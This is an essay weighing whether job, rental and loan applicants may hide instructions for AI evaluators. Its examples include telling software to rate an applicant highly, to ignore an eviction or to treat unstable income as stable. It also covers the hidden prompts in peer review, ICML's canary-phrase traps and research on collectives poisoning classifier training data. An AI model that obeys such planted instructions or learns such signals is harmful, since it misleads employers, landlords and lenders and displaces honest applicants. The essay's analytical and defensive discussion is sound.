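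Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an EU Court of Justice ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A recruiter who reads the top 50 applications might say that a person made the decision, but the court rejected a similar argument. If nobody opens the applications below 50th place, Dana has a good argument that the ranking decided her case. But the SCHUFA ruling did not concern hiring, and an employer could reply that its recruiter sometimes looks further down the list.

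The court ruled in 2025 on what an explanation must contain (case C-203/22). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her credit by computer. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result may help. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it.

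For Dana, a useful answer might be that she would have ranked third instead of seventh if her résumé had mentioned payroll reconciliation. She could then add the phrase openly to her next application. The answer would reveal one weakness in the filter but not the whole scoring system.

The ruling also limits trade secret claims. A company that makes one must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A country may not simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. This is close to what Cofone and Strandburg recommend, because someone other than the company decides what must stay secret.

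Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers hiring software that the Act classes as high-risk, and it can apply even when a human makes the final choice. The employer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules, possibly until December 2027. It also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR.

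Timing limits all these rights. An organisation normally has a month to answer a request under the GDPR and can sometimes take three. The hospital may have hired its payroll manager by then, so an explanation is more likely to help Dana with her next application than to get her an interview for this job.

### American rules and *Mobley v. Workday*

American employment law generally forbids employers to use characteristics such as age or sex against people, but Cofone and Strandburg note that it does not require employers to disclose their criteria. An applicant may therefore have a right against discrimination but no easy way to find out whether an employer has violated it.

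Some states have tried to close this gap. A law Colorado passed in 2024 would require employers to tell applicants the main reasons for an AI-assisted rejection, let them correct wrong data and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 and have argued repeatedly about rewriting it. Because the dates and wording of both the Colorado and European rules are in dispute, an applicant needs to check which rules are in force on the day she is rejected.

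California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that discrimination law covers automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. A rejected applicant can ask for these records in a lawsuit, but the regulations give no general right to an explanation. From 1 January 2027, the state's privacy regulations also require businesses that let software replace, or largely replace, human judgement in hiring to tell applicants beforehand and explain on request how the software worked. In some cases, businesses must also let applicants opt out. Employers can avoid these duties by having a person properly review the results, and California's privacy law does not cover most non-profit organisations, including many hospitals.

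In the best-known lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and that the software discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, so a software company may be liable for screening it does on employers' behalf. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software was biased.

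The case matters to someone like Dana because a court can order a company to hand over evidence that no applicant could obtain alone. Thousands of rejections can also reveal a pattern that 20 cannot. But a lawsuit takes years, and few people can afford to bring one over a single lost interview. Hidden text could also damage her claim. In American discrimination cases, an employer can often reduce what it must pay if it later discovers serious misconduct by the person suing.

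Where recourse is missing or too slow, Dana comes closer to showing that she had no better option. She would still need to explain why she chose a hidden instruction, which cannot reveal why she was rejected or correct the software for anyone else.

### Hidden instructions in peer review

Scientists face similar secrecy in peer review, where other researchers assess their papers anonymously. Many conferences forbid reviewers to hand this job to a chatbot, but an author can rarely tell whether a reviewer has obeyed. In July 2025 reporters at the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI systems in 17 papers from 14 institutions. Some were requests for a favourable review. A Waseda University professor who co-wrote one of the papers defended the practice as a way to counter lazy reviewers who use AI.

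This is a better excuse than most job applicants have, because the reviewers would be breaking a rule they knew about. But an instruction to praise the paper is a strange way to enforce that rule, since an author whose trap works gets a good review and so has good reason not to report the reviewer. To catch the reviewer, the author only needs to hide a request that leaves a harmless trace in the review, such as an unusual phrase, and can then report the reviewer to the organisers.

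The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) drew the same distinction that month. They accepted hidden prompts meant to detect the use of AI, but called it misconduct to hide a prompt to get a favourable review, even from a reviewer who was not allowed to use AI. They compared this to bribery, where an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though reviewers are not supposed to take bribes.

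For the 2026 conference, the organisers themselves hid instructions in the papers for any language model to include particular phrases in its review. In March 2026 they rejected 497 papers because each was linked to a reviewer who had agreed not to use AI and then used it.

Choosing the phrases at random makes such a trap reliable. Suppose the organisers pick one phrase for each paper from a list of 10,000, and an honest reviewer happens to use one phrase from the list. The chance that it is the phrase they picked is one in 10,000, so they could expect two false matches in 20,000 such reviews. If they require a second phrase from a separate list of the same size, and the reviewer happens to use one from that list too, the chance of a false match falls to one in 100 million.

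The trap was covert, but it enforced a rule the reviewers had accepted, and it contained no instruction to raise or lower any paper's score. The penalty is harder to defend because it also affected co-authors who may have known nothing about the review.

Dana could use a similar trace to find out whether a chatbot had written her rejection letter, and Carlos would lose nothing. The trace would not reveal the hospital's criteria, and it would not work if the software produced only a score. It also would not prove that the hospital had done anything wrong, unless the hospital had promised that a person would read every application.

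## Collective and public forms of resistance

Dana could learn a little about one hospital from a trace in one rejection letter. Thousands of applicants who compared their results would learn far more, and together they could also change the data that hiring software learns from. Defenders of hidden text sometimes appeal to the good reputation of such campaigns. But a group can act secretly for private gain, and one person can act openly for everyone's benefit, so it matters whether the justification rests on acting collectively, acting openly or benefiting the public.

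### Data activism and data strikes

Data activism means using, withholding or altering data, usually together with others, to contest how institutions use it. The media scholar Stefania Milan helped develop the idea. Her *Resistance in the data-driven society* (2024) describes "reactive data activism" as using technical means to respond to threats to people's rights from companies and governments. Her examples of resistance range from browsing anonymously to pulling down "smart" lampposts, as protesters did in Hong Kong in 2019 because they feared the posts contained facial recognition software.

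Milan divides resistance into six tactics. Self-defence, subversion and avoidance are defensive and deal with the technology itself. Teaching people about data, telling different stories about technology and campaigning for better laws are "productive", because they try to change norms and rules. Hidden text would fit best under subversion, which for Milan includes polluting data collection, as TrackMeNot and AdNauseam try to do.

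Milan counts both organised acts and quiet, uncoordinated ones as resistance if they have political intent. This is a reasonable way to classify what people do, but not to judge whether they were right to do it. Two applicants may hide the same instruction in their files, one to defy automated hiring and the other just to get the job, and Carlos loses the interview in either case.

The simplest collective tactic, the data strike, avoids this problem because it involves no false data. *Data Leverage* (2020) defines a data strike as withholding or deleting data so that an organisation has less to train and run its systems on. People can stop using a service, use privacy tools or, where the law allows, demand that a company delete the data it holds. Strikers can also choose to worsen only part of a service, such as a company's recommendations for one genre of film.

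A strike deceives nobody, but it suits customers better than applicants. Dana can keep her data from the hospital only by not applying. She could ask the hospital to delete her application after rejecting her, but one deletion would make no difference to the software.

### How a small group can change what a system learns

Withholding data makes a system less accurate, but people who alter their data in an agreed way can make it do something specific. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how many people must take part.

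In their model, a firm trains a classifier on data from a large population. Each person supplies features *x*, such as the text of a résumé, and a label *y*, such as a skill. Some people form a collective and all make the same change. They add a signal to their features, which turns *x* into *g*(*x*), and they attach a target label *y*\*. The firm trains its classifier *f* on everyone's data mixed together. The collective's success, *S*, is the probability that *f* gives the label *y*\* to a randomly chosen person who adds the signal later. If the firm chooses the best possible classifier for the data it has, then

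*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · Δ · ξ.

- α is the collective's share of the population.
- ξ measures how rare the signal is. It is an upper limit on the share of ordinary, unaltered data that already carries the signal.
- Δ measures how strongly ordinary data count against the target label. Among people who carry the signal, it is the largest gap between the probability of the likeliest label and the probability of *y*\*. It can't exceed 1.

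The classifier in effect predicts the most common label among the people who carry the signal. Members of the collective all pair the signal with *y*\*. Outsiders who carry it may have other labels, but if the signal is rare, there are hardly any of them. A tiny share of the population can therefore be a large majority of the people who carry the signal. In the worst case for the collective, Δ = 1, the formula guarantees the following success rates.

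| Ordinary data with the signal (ξ) | Collective of 1% | Collective of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 90.1% | 98.1% |
| 0.5% | 50.5% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 81.0% |

These are minimums, so a collective may do better. It may also do worse if the firm's classifier is far from optimal, because a poorly trained model may not learn the signal.

One person in a large population has almost no influence of this kind. A hidden instruction, by contrast, affects how a model reads a single document, so one person can use it alone. Baxi and colleagues found that its advantage fades as other people copy it. A collective's influence over the classifier, however, grows with its membership. But if there are only three interviews, not everybody will get one, even if everybody can obtain the right label.

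### The freelancers' résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to tag each résumé with up to ten computing skills, and kept the rest for testing. In over 2,000 training runs, they varied how many training résumés contained a rare formatting character.

When members of the simulated collective added the character and changed their own tags, Hardt and colleagues could control the model's output with fewer than 125 résumés, or under 0.5% of the training data. In a second version, people who already had the target tag changed only their text. Once about 10% of those people took part (between 1% and 5% of all the résumés), the model reliably included that tag among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first.

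This is impressive engineering, but the collective taught the model something false, that a formatting character is a sign of skill as, say, a web developer. The researchers measured success by adding the character to every test résumé, regardless of its owner's skills. They call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because individuals legitimately pursue their own interests when these differ from the firm's. A critic would dispute the assumption that this way of pursuing them is legitimate. A real web developer who lost work to someone who used the character would have the same complaint as Carlos, even though several hundred people had planned it.

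A second strategy is easier to defend. A collective can try to make the classifier ignore a signal, such as a sensitive demographic feature, instead of planting one. Each member leaves her features unchanged and takes the label that is most probable given her other features. Suppose the hospital's software has learned from past decisions that an early graduation year predicts rejection. If a group could break that link, every older applicant would benefit, including those who had never heard of the group, and younger applicants would lose only the advantage the bias had given them.

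The strategy is hard for applicants to use because it relies on labels, which they rarely control. In hiring data, the label is often the employer's own decision to interview or reject.

The shared benefit also weakens people's reasons to join. In Hardt and colleagues' simple model of membership, joining imposes a burden *c*, and someone who stays out still receives a fraction γ of the benefit. A self-interested person joins only if the collective's success rate, *S*(α), is greater than *c* / (1 − γ). If the burden is 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, the success rate must already be above 50%. If outsiders get all of it, as they would if the software stopped using age, no self-interested person joins. Such a campaign needs members who care about other people, which counts in its favour morally but makes it hard to start.

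### Minority groups and rival groups

In *Fairness for the People, by the People*, Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025) adapted the strategy for minorities whom a classifier treats unfairly. Their methods estimate which minority members with an unfavourable label would have had a favourable one if they had belonged to the majority, for instance by comparing them with the most similar majority members. Those most likely to have had a favourable label then switch their labels. In a small example on the project's web page, *Minority Collective Action for User-Side Fairness*, six switches cut the measured unfairness by over 75% with almost no loss of accuracy.

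The team also tried the methods on six established datasets, measuring unfairness as the gap between the groups' error rates. The best-informed method did nearly as well when the collective had data on only ten majority members, though it could then need more switches. But Ben-Dov and colleagues showed that a minority acting alone can't in general achieve perfect fairness, even if every member takes part. Past a certain number of switches, unfairness rose again, which they interpret as a shift of the burden to the majority.

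Whether switching a label is honest depends on what the label means. In Ben-Dov and colleagues' hiring example, applicants with little formal education describe shop work as sales experience and running shifts as management. Dana did the same when she reworded "pay queries", but here many people do it and the software learns from them. Each résumé is true, a recruiter can read every word, and the next applicant gets a fairer assessment. But one of the datasets concerns income, and a person on a low wage cannot truthfully relabel herself a high earner. Ben-Dov and colleagues also warn that malicious groups could use collective methods to harm other communities.

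Several groups may also try to steer the same system towards different outcomes. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier guarantee to any number of groups. A group does better if others link its signal to the same outcome, and worse if they link it to a different one. In the experiments with badly coordinated groups in *Sync or Sink* (2025), mistakes in the labels did the most damage, so organisers may do better to train a small group well than to recruit a large one. This favours people who are already well organised. A professional association could steer a hiring system more easily than cleaners who have never met, so collective action does not automatically help the weak.

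### Couriers who declined and drivers who hung phones in trees

Two American campaigns against delivery apps show that calling a tactic collective does little to settle whether it is legitimate. One began in October 2019, when Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who delivered meals for DoorDash in Pennsylvania, started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow. They had noticed that when one driver refused an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more money. They urged drivers to refuse any order paying less than $7, and by 2021 the group had about 40,000 members, according to Bloomberg's *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021).

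Members refused orders using a button the company provided, and they published their reasons. DoorDash replied that drivers were free to refuse orders but complained that coordinated refusals slowed deliveries. If the tactic worked, the next driver got a better offer, whether or not he belonged to the group.

It is less clear how well #DeclineNow worked. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports an informal trial in which drivers who chose their orders grossed $21.15 an hour, compared with $12.41 for those who accepted everything. This suggests being selective pays, but not that joint refusals raised the rates for everyone. In *Decline Now*, Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used a mathematical model and found that once there are too many drivers for the available work, those who take part lose more than those who don't. They suggest organising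 in shifts to reduce the surplus.

The campaign also had less admirable sides. Moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 rule, and a former moderator told Bloomberg she had suspended hundreds. Some drivers used an outdated version of the app to see tips that DoorDash hid until after delivery. DoorDash said it hid them so more drivers would get valuable orders. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but drivers who can see the tips do have an advantage over those who can't.

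The other campaign was barely public. In 2020, drivers for Amazon Flex, an app for people who deliver in their own cars, hung smartphones in trees outside Whole Foods shops and delivery stations near Chicago. They did this because Amazon's software offered some jobs to the nearest phones. Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* (2020) describes how drivers linked their own phones to those in the trees, waited nearby and beat their rivals to the orders by a fraction of a second. Other drivers believed an organiser was charging for the service.

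These drivers were also acting together against a powerful company, during a period of severe unemployment. But Amazon still got its parcels delivered at the same price, and the people who lost out were drivers without a phone in a tree, some of whom complained to Amazon. After the scheme apparently stopped working, several drivers said they were getting more routes, even when they were miles from the shops, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted*.

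If all the couriers refuse low offers, DoorDash has to pay more or leave meals undelivered. If all the Flex drivers hang phones in trees, they still share the same number of orders, but they have bought extra phones. Hidden instructions in job applications resemble the phones. Suppose 300 of 500 applicants agree to hide instructions, the instructions always lift them above the others, and the recruiter reads 50 applications. Each member's chance of being read rises from an average of 10% to about 17%, and the 200 honest applicants have no chance. Organising makes things worse for the honest applicants, because one person acting alone could have taken only one of the 50 places.

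The same 300 people could instead each demand an explanation of their score where the law provides for one. The hospital would have to answer them, and nobody would lose an interview.

### Deception in the service of testing

Some people deceive institutions to find out how those institutions treat the public. American fair-housing groups send testers who pose as tenants or buyers. Typically a black tester and a white tester with similar stories ask about the same flat, and the group compares the answers.

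The Supreme Court considered the practice in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Sylvia Coleman, a black tester in Virginia, repeatedly asked a company about flats. The company told her there were none, but told Kent Willis, a white tester, about vacancies. The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it isn't. The court held that Coleman could sue, even though she had never wanted a flat and had expected to hear a lie. Willis could not sue on the same ground, because the company had told him the truth.

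There is a good case that testers' deception is morally right, though the court's ruling does not establish this, since it was about who may sue. Discrimination of this sort is almost invisible to any one victim, who is told only that the flat has gone. The tester's lie wastes a few minutes of an honest agent's time, and the tester doesn't take a home that someone else needs. Her organisation also intends to disclose what she did, since the evidence is useless otherwise.

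Researchers have tried to test websites in the same way. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles and job advertisements on recruitment sites to see whether the algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms banned false information, and the researchers feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A federal judge, John Bates, ruled that breaking a site's terms of service would not by itself make their plan a crime under that law. He therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protected such research or whether a website could sue for breach of contract.

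Fake job applicants can displace real ones, a harm that fake tenants usually don't cause. If a recruiter reads only 50 applications and two are fake, two real ones go unread. Researchers can limit this harm by sending few applications to each employer and declining invitations immediately, but they can't eliminate it.

A proper test of age bias would compare two applications that differed only in the applicant's apparent age, and neither would need a hidden instruction. Dana might say that she too is testing the hospital, but her instruction to rate her highly tests whether the software follows instructions from applicants. That is worth knowing, though it wouldn't show whether the software has an age bias.

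She would not learn much from one pair of applications either. Suppose employers call back 25% of one group and 10% of another, the rates for black applicants in the study of "whitened" résumés. If the decisions are independent, both applicants get the same result in about 70% of pairs, and the one from the disadvantaged group does better in another 7.5%. Researchers need hundreds of pairs to measure the gap, which is a practical reason for organisations to do the testing.

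### Publicity and the acceptance of consequences

John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy, by people who accept the legal consequences. A hidden instruction may break no law, but the same features can help distinguish a protest against an employer's rules from an attempt to evade them. The #DeclineNow couriers were allowed to refuse orders, so they did not need to justify their refusals as civil disobedience.

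Rosa Parks, whom Milan cites, fits the definition well. In 1955 she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and the police arrested her. Seats were scarce, so her protest disadvantaged another passenger, but he lost only a priority that an unjust rule had given him. She also acted openly, so everybody could see what she had done and argue about it.

Publicity matters partly because protesters may be wrong. Someone who announces what she is doing lets other people correct her, and accepting a penalty is evidence that she isn't acting just for her own advantage. This partly answers the worry about applicants who judge their own case.

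Some justified disobedience is secret, though. Milan also mentions the Dutch citizens who hid Jews from the Nazis, and nobody thinks they should have told the authorities or accepted punishment. Candice Delmas's defence of covert disobedience draws on the same intuition. Secrecy was the only way to protect the people in hiding, and the citizens were not taking hiding places from other victims. But Dana's secrecy protects her chance of an interview, partly at the expense of people who may be in the same position.

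On a milder view, protesters need only own up afterwards. Animal rights activists, for example, may break into a laboratory at night without warning, because a warning would defeat the purpose, and then claim responsibility. In hiring, the timing of the admission would be crucial. If Dana told the recruiter about her instruction before anyone chose whom to interview, the hospital could restore the proper order and fix its filter, and Carlos would lose nothing, though Dana would probably lose her own chance of the job. If she waited until she had the job, it would be too late to help Carlos.

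### Can one hidden instruction be a protest?

Dana can protest alone, but a protest has to communicate something, and her hidden instruction is designed not to. If it works, the recruiter sees a strong candidate and no objection to automated hiring, and if the software discards it, nobody sees anything. The recruiter learns of the instruction only by catching her, and it then looks like cheating, because she told the software to rate her highly and asked for nothing on anyone else's behalf.

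Fame Razak comes closer than most, because he let a newspaper print his name and his reasons. That took some courage and helped start a public argument about screening. But he spoke after the interview invitations had arrived, and his reason was that he was entitled to do what the agencies did, which is a claim about fairness to himself. He did not say he had offered to give up the interviews.

An applicant can object to automated screening in one visible sentence in her application. She might lose the interview, as people often suffer for protesting, but the recruiter would know what she was objecting to and no other applicant would be worse off.

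## Tenants and borrowers

Dana might lose an interview over a visible sentence of protest, but she can apply for another job the same week. A tenant who must leave her flat by the end of the month has more to lose by annoying a landlord. A lender's software may correctly predict that a borrower can't afford the loan, in which case fooling it could leave him worse off.

### What the software reads

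Tenant-screening software mostly reads records that other people supply, unlike hiring software, which mostly reads a document that the applicant wrote. It typically gathers credit history, eviction filings and criminal records, and often turns them into a score. RICS's *Tenant Application Screening*, guidance from a professional body for surveyors, says that some tools also check an applicant's job and income against online databases. Similarly, a credit agency calculates a score from a borrower's past debts, and the lender considers it alongside the borrower's income and current debts.

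An applicant can't inject text into a score of this kind, because her words never enter the calculation. Injection is possible only when a language model reads something she provides, such as a letter or a bank statement. In some lending software, a model now reads the application data, the uploaded documents and any free text, then recommends approval or refusal (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber 2026, *PIBench*). Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber tested 16 models on invented loan applications, and the models resisted about 93% of injections unaided and 98% when the software marked off outside material. Their company, Taktile, sells such software. America's Credit Unions, a trade body for lenders, takes the risk seriously enough to suggest in *Issues in AI* that a person approve a loan before the money goes out.

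It is unclear how many lenders use language models in this way, and there is even less evidence about landlords. No tenant or borrower is publicly known to have hidden instructions for an AI evaluator. Perhaps few people try it, or those who do aren't caught. The injection cases below are invented.

### Errors in tenant reports

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator for consumer finance, analysed more than 24,000 complaints about tenant background checks. Over 16,000 were about incorrect information, and another 4,500 were about the difficulty of getting a company to fix a mistake. Some renters had lost homes because of records that belonged to someone else. People complain when something has gone wrong, so these figures can't show what share of all background checks contain errors.

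One cause of errors is careless matching. Suppose 40 people in a city are called Angela Brown, and a landlord has evicted one of them. A company that matches records by name alone will put the eviction on all 40 reports, and 39 of them will be wrong. In 2021 the CFPB issued an opinion that matching by name alone was illegal, but Hudson Cook's *Regulatory Reversal* lists it among the guidance the agency has since withdrawn. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which the opinion interpreted, still requires companies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible.

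The reports also rarely include rent payment history, which is what a landlord would most like to know. Credit files record the rent payments of only about 2% of American renters, according to industry estimates cited by the CFPB, so landlords rely on proxies such as card debts and court filings. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Tenant Screening* (2026) argues that software makes blanket rules, such as refusing anyone with an eviction record, even harsher because it can't weigh an individual's circumstances.

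### Mary Louis and SafeRent

In 2021, Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that goes directly to the landlord. The management company turned her down because of her score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm. She sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent on time or early for 16 years (Bedayn, 2024, *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*). The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening."

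The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* describes a score between 200 and 800 that relied heavily on credit history and evictions but ignored vouchers. A voucher covers more than 73% of the rent on average, according to Cohen Milstein, one of the firms that represented Louis. At that average, a tenant whose rent is $2,000 would pay less than $540, but the score was calculated as if the tenant owed the full $2,000.

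Louis and another black voucher-holder, Monica Douglas, sued in 2022. They argued that SafeRent's score disproportionately excluded black and Hispanic voucher-holders, and voucher-holders in general, in breach of the federal Fair Housing Act and state law. They did not have to show that SafeRent meant to discriminate. SafeRent replied that landlords made the final decision. In July 2023 the judge let the discrimination claims proceed but dismissed a consumer-protection claim. SafeRent then settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

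Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.1 million for the lawyers. For five years, it may not give landlords a score or recommendation on an applicant it knows has a voucher, unless an outside body has found the score valid for voucher holders. Landlords who order its scores for ordinary market lettings must certify that the applicant has no voucher. SafeRent may still pass on background records and ordinary credit scores. The payments went to people rejected in Massachusetts, but a press report republished by Cohen Milstein says the change in scoring applies nationwide. In its *Final Approval Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts kept authority over enforcement for the five years.

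A hidden instruction could not have changed Louis's score, because the score did not depend on anything she wrote. The lawsuit did change how SafeRent treats other voucher-holders, but it ended more than three years after her rejection. By then she had moved to a flat that cost $200 more in a less desirable area.

### Another woman's eviction

Suppose Angela Brown has always paid her rent, but her tenant screening report includes another Angela Brown's eviction, and a landlord has already rejected her because of it. She applies for a second flat, where a language model reads her application together with the report. In the application, she hides an instruction telling the model to disregard the eviction record.

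If the instruction works, the landlord gets a more accurate picture of Angela. Cofone and Strandburg would call this strategic error correction. Angela has an advantage over Dana because she knows that she has never lost a home, while Dana could only guess that the software had misjudged her.

But the hidden instruction doesn't prove that the eviction isn't Angela's. Someone with a genuine eviction could hide the same words, and the landlord couldn't tell the two apart. A visible note with the court file attached, showing the other woman's date of birth, would settle the matter, and the model would read it too. A landlord might refuse to consider the note, as Louis's management company refused to consider her references, but that company could not change the score either. Hiding the instruction helps Angela only if the software takes account of what she writes and an open note would put the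 landlord off. It might put him off if he hadn't noticed the eviction and began to wonder why she was so anxious about it. She would then have a good excuse for hiding the instruction.

The next household in the queue may lose the flat, but it would have got it only because of a mistake. Angela asks the software to ignore one false record, not to put her first. She also takes a risk, since a landlord who finds the text may assume she was hiding a real eviction. The false record will also still be there when she applies for her next flat.

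### An unstable income

Owen is a self-employed roofer who earns $6,500 a month for half the year and $1,500 a month for the other half. He spends $2,200 a month on living costs and wants a loan with monthly payments of $1,200. On average he would have $600 a month to spare, but in each slow month he would be $1,900 short. If the loan began in the slow season and he had $4,000 in savings, he would miss a payment in the third month. He hides an instruction telling the lender's software to treat his income as stable.

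Every figure in Owen's application is true, but he is asking the software to draw a false conclusion from them. The conclusion matters because the swings in his income would make him miss a payment. He might still complain that the lender is too rigid. If the loan began in the busy season, he would save $18,600 before the slow season and would need only $11,400 of it. A sensible lender might delay the start or let him pay more in summer and less in winter. Owen could ask for that openly, whereas his instruction would get him the fixed payments he can't meet.

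Owen probably doesn't take anyone's place, because a lender can usually make another loan. But he may make borrowing more expensive for others. Suppose the lender loses $10,000 on each default, and 3% of borrowers with stable incomes default, compared with 12% of those with unstable ones. The expected loss is $300 on a stable borrower and $1,200 on an unstable one. If ten in every hundred borrowers whom the lender classes as stable are really like Owen, its average loss rises to $390. It will probably try to recover the extra $90 from each of them, including the 90 who told the truth.

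Owen may harm himself most. He could lose his savings, his credit rating and his house, if he used it as security. He might reply that this is his own business, and that lenders also refuse people who would have repaid. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to stop him from borrowing for his own good, but he is also putting the lender's money at risk and has hidden the size of that risk from the lender.

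The case of a tenant who really was evicted is harder to judge. Suppose Lena lost her job three years ago, fell behind on her rent and had to leave. She now earns enough to pay, but landlords keep turning her down, so she hides the same instruction that Angela did.

| | Angela, wrong record | Lena, real but old record | Owen, unstable income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the evaluator reach a true conclusion? | Yes | Perhaps, but by ignoring a true and relevant fact | No |
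| How great is the need? | Great, though she can dispute the record | Great, and she has no error to dispute | Depends on what the loan is for |
| What does the other party risk? | Little | Some risk of unpaid rent | A default |
| What do rivals lose? | Only what the error gave them | Possibly a flat they had a better claim to | Possibly money, through higher interest |
| What does the person risk? | Rejection if the landlord finds out | The same, and a second eviction if her income falls | Debt she or he can't repay, and perhaps a home |

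### Disputing a report and asking for reasons

Angela can legally challenge the record itself. CFPB's *Review your rental background check* explains that a landlord who refuses an applicant because of a report must tell her so and name the company that produced it. She can then get a free copy if she asks within 60 days, and dispute the error with both that company and whoever supplied the information. If they break the law, she may be able to sue.

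The company generally has 30 days to investigate, and the flat may be gone by then. The CFPB found in 2022 that many landlords also fail to send the notice. The Real Deal's *The Problem with Tenant Screening Reports* (2022) reports that landlords need not show tenants the report, and that employees handling credit-report disputes each process about 90 a day, which is just over five minutes per dispute in an eight-hour day. But a successful dispute, unlike her hidden instruction, would help Angela with later landlords.

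Borrowers have a more useful right. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or say that he can ask for them. If Owen learned that irregular income was the problem, he could apply for a smaller loan or send several years of tax returns. Angela would have to work out for herself what in her report had counted against her.

These rights still exist in 2026, but the federal government is doing less to enforce them. The CFPB revoked nearly 70 guidance documents in May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) says the agency received a record number of complaints about credit reporting in 2025 while largely suspending new rules and enforcement in that area. *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* (Hill, 2026) mentions that the agency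 has since cut back its fair-lending rules too.

State law may not fill the gap. CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025) interprets the federal act as overriding state laws across broad areas of credit reporting. CU Times' *CFPB Reasserts Broad Federal Preemption of State Credit Reporting Laws* (2025) says these areas include dispute procedures and refusal notices. Courts may disagree with the agency, but a tenant looking for a home this month can't wait for a ruling. Weak enforcement makes it easier for Angela to argue that she had no better option, but it doesn't help Owen much because his problem is not an error in a report.

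### False statements to lenders

The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1014* (2024) makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence a loan decision by a federally insured bank, a mortgage lender or various other institutions. The maximum penalty is 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The statute does not list private landlords, but a tenant who lies to one could be liable under general fraud law.

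A forged payslip would clearly be a false statement, but Owen's bare instruction might not be. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. When a debt collector billed him for the full amount with interest, he disputed the figure and said he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The U.S. Supreme Court held that section 1014 covers false statements but not true ones that mislead, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether his words were false in context. The Supreme Court relied partly on a 1982 ruling that a man who deposited bad cheques had not broken this law, because a cheque does not assert any fact.

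Owen's instruction, like Dana's, doesn't assert a fact, though a prosecutor could argue that it implies one. Other laws could also apply to him. After the ruling on cheques, Congress created a separate offence of bank fraud, which covers schemes to defraud a bank and suits a hidden instruction better. For mortgages insured by the federal housing department, another section of the U.S. Code (2011) punishes anyone who wilfully overvalues an income.

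Prosecutions under section 1014 are rare. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that tracks federal cases, counted 28 in the first six months of the 2026 fiscal year. Owen is more likely to face consequences under his loan agreement, since many agreements let the lender demand immediate repayment from a borrower who misled it.

### The argument from need

People can usually survive missing out on a particular job, but those who lose their home can quickly lose their health, their work and sometimes custody of their children. Need this severe can excuse acts that would otherwise be wrong. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius argued that a person in desperate need may use what belongs to someone else, as when a starving man takes food. But the person must first try every other way to meet the need, must not take from an owner whose need is just as great, and should repay the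 owner if possible.

Louis came close to meeting the first condition. She had given notice on her old home, had a granddaughter to look after, and had sent her references to a company that would not consider them. If a hidden request could have made the software account for her voucher, it would have been hard to blame her for trying one. A tenant who pays her rent also meets the condition about repayment.

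The condition about equal need is harder to meet. A company with hundreds of flats doesn't need any one of them the way Louis needed a home, but the next family in the queue might. Angela can answer that the family would get the flat only because of an error, but Lena can't, and she has no way of knowing whether that family is sleeping in a car.

The landlord is also entitled to accurate evidence about whether an applicant will pay. If a tenant stops paying, he may lose months of rent before he can let the flat again, and a landlord with only one flat may need that rent to pay his mortgage. He has no reason to want another woman's eviction on Angela's report, and Louis's management company had good reason to read her references. But a landlord does have a reason to want to know about Lena's eviction. She would do better to disclose it and offer proof of her present income, or a guarantor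 if she can find one.

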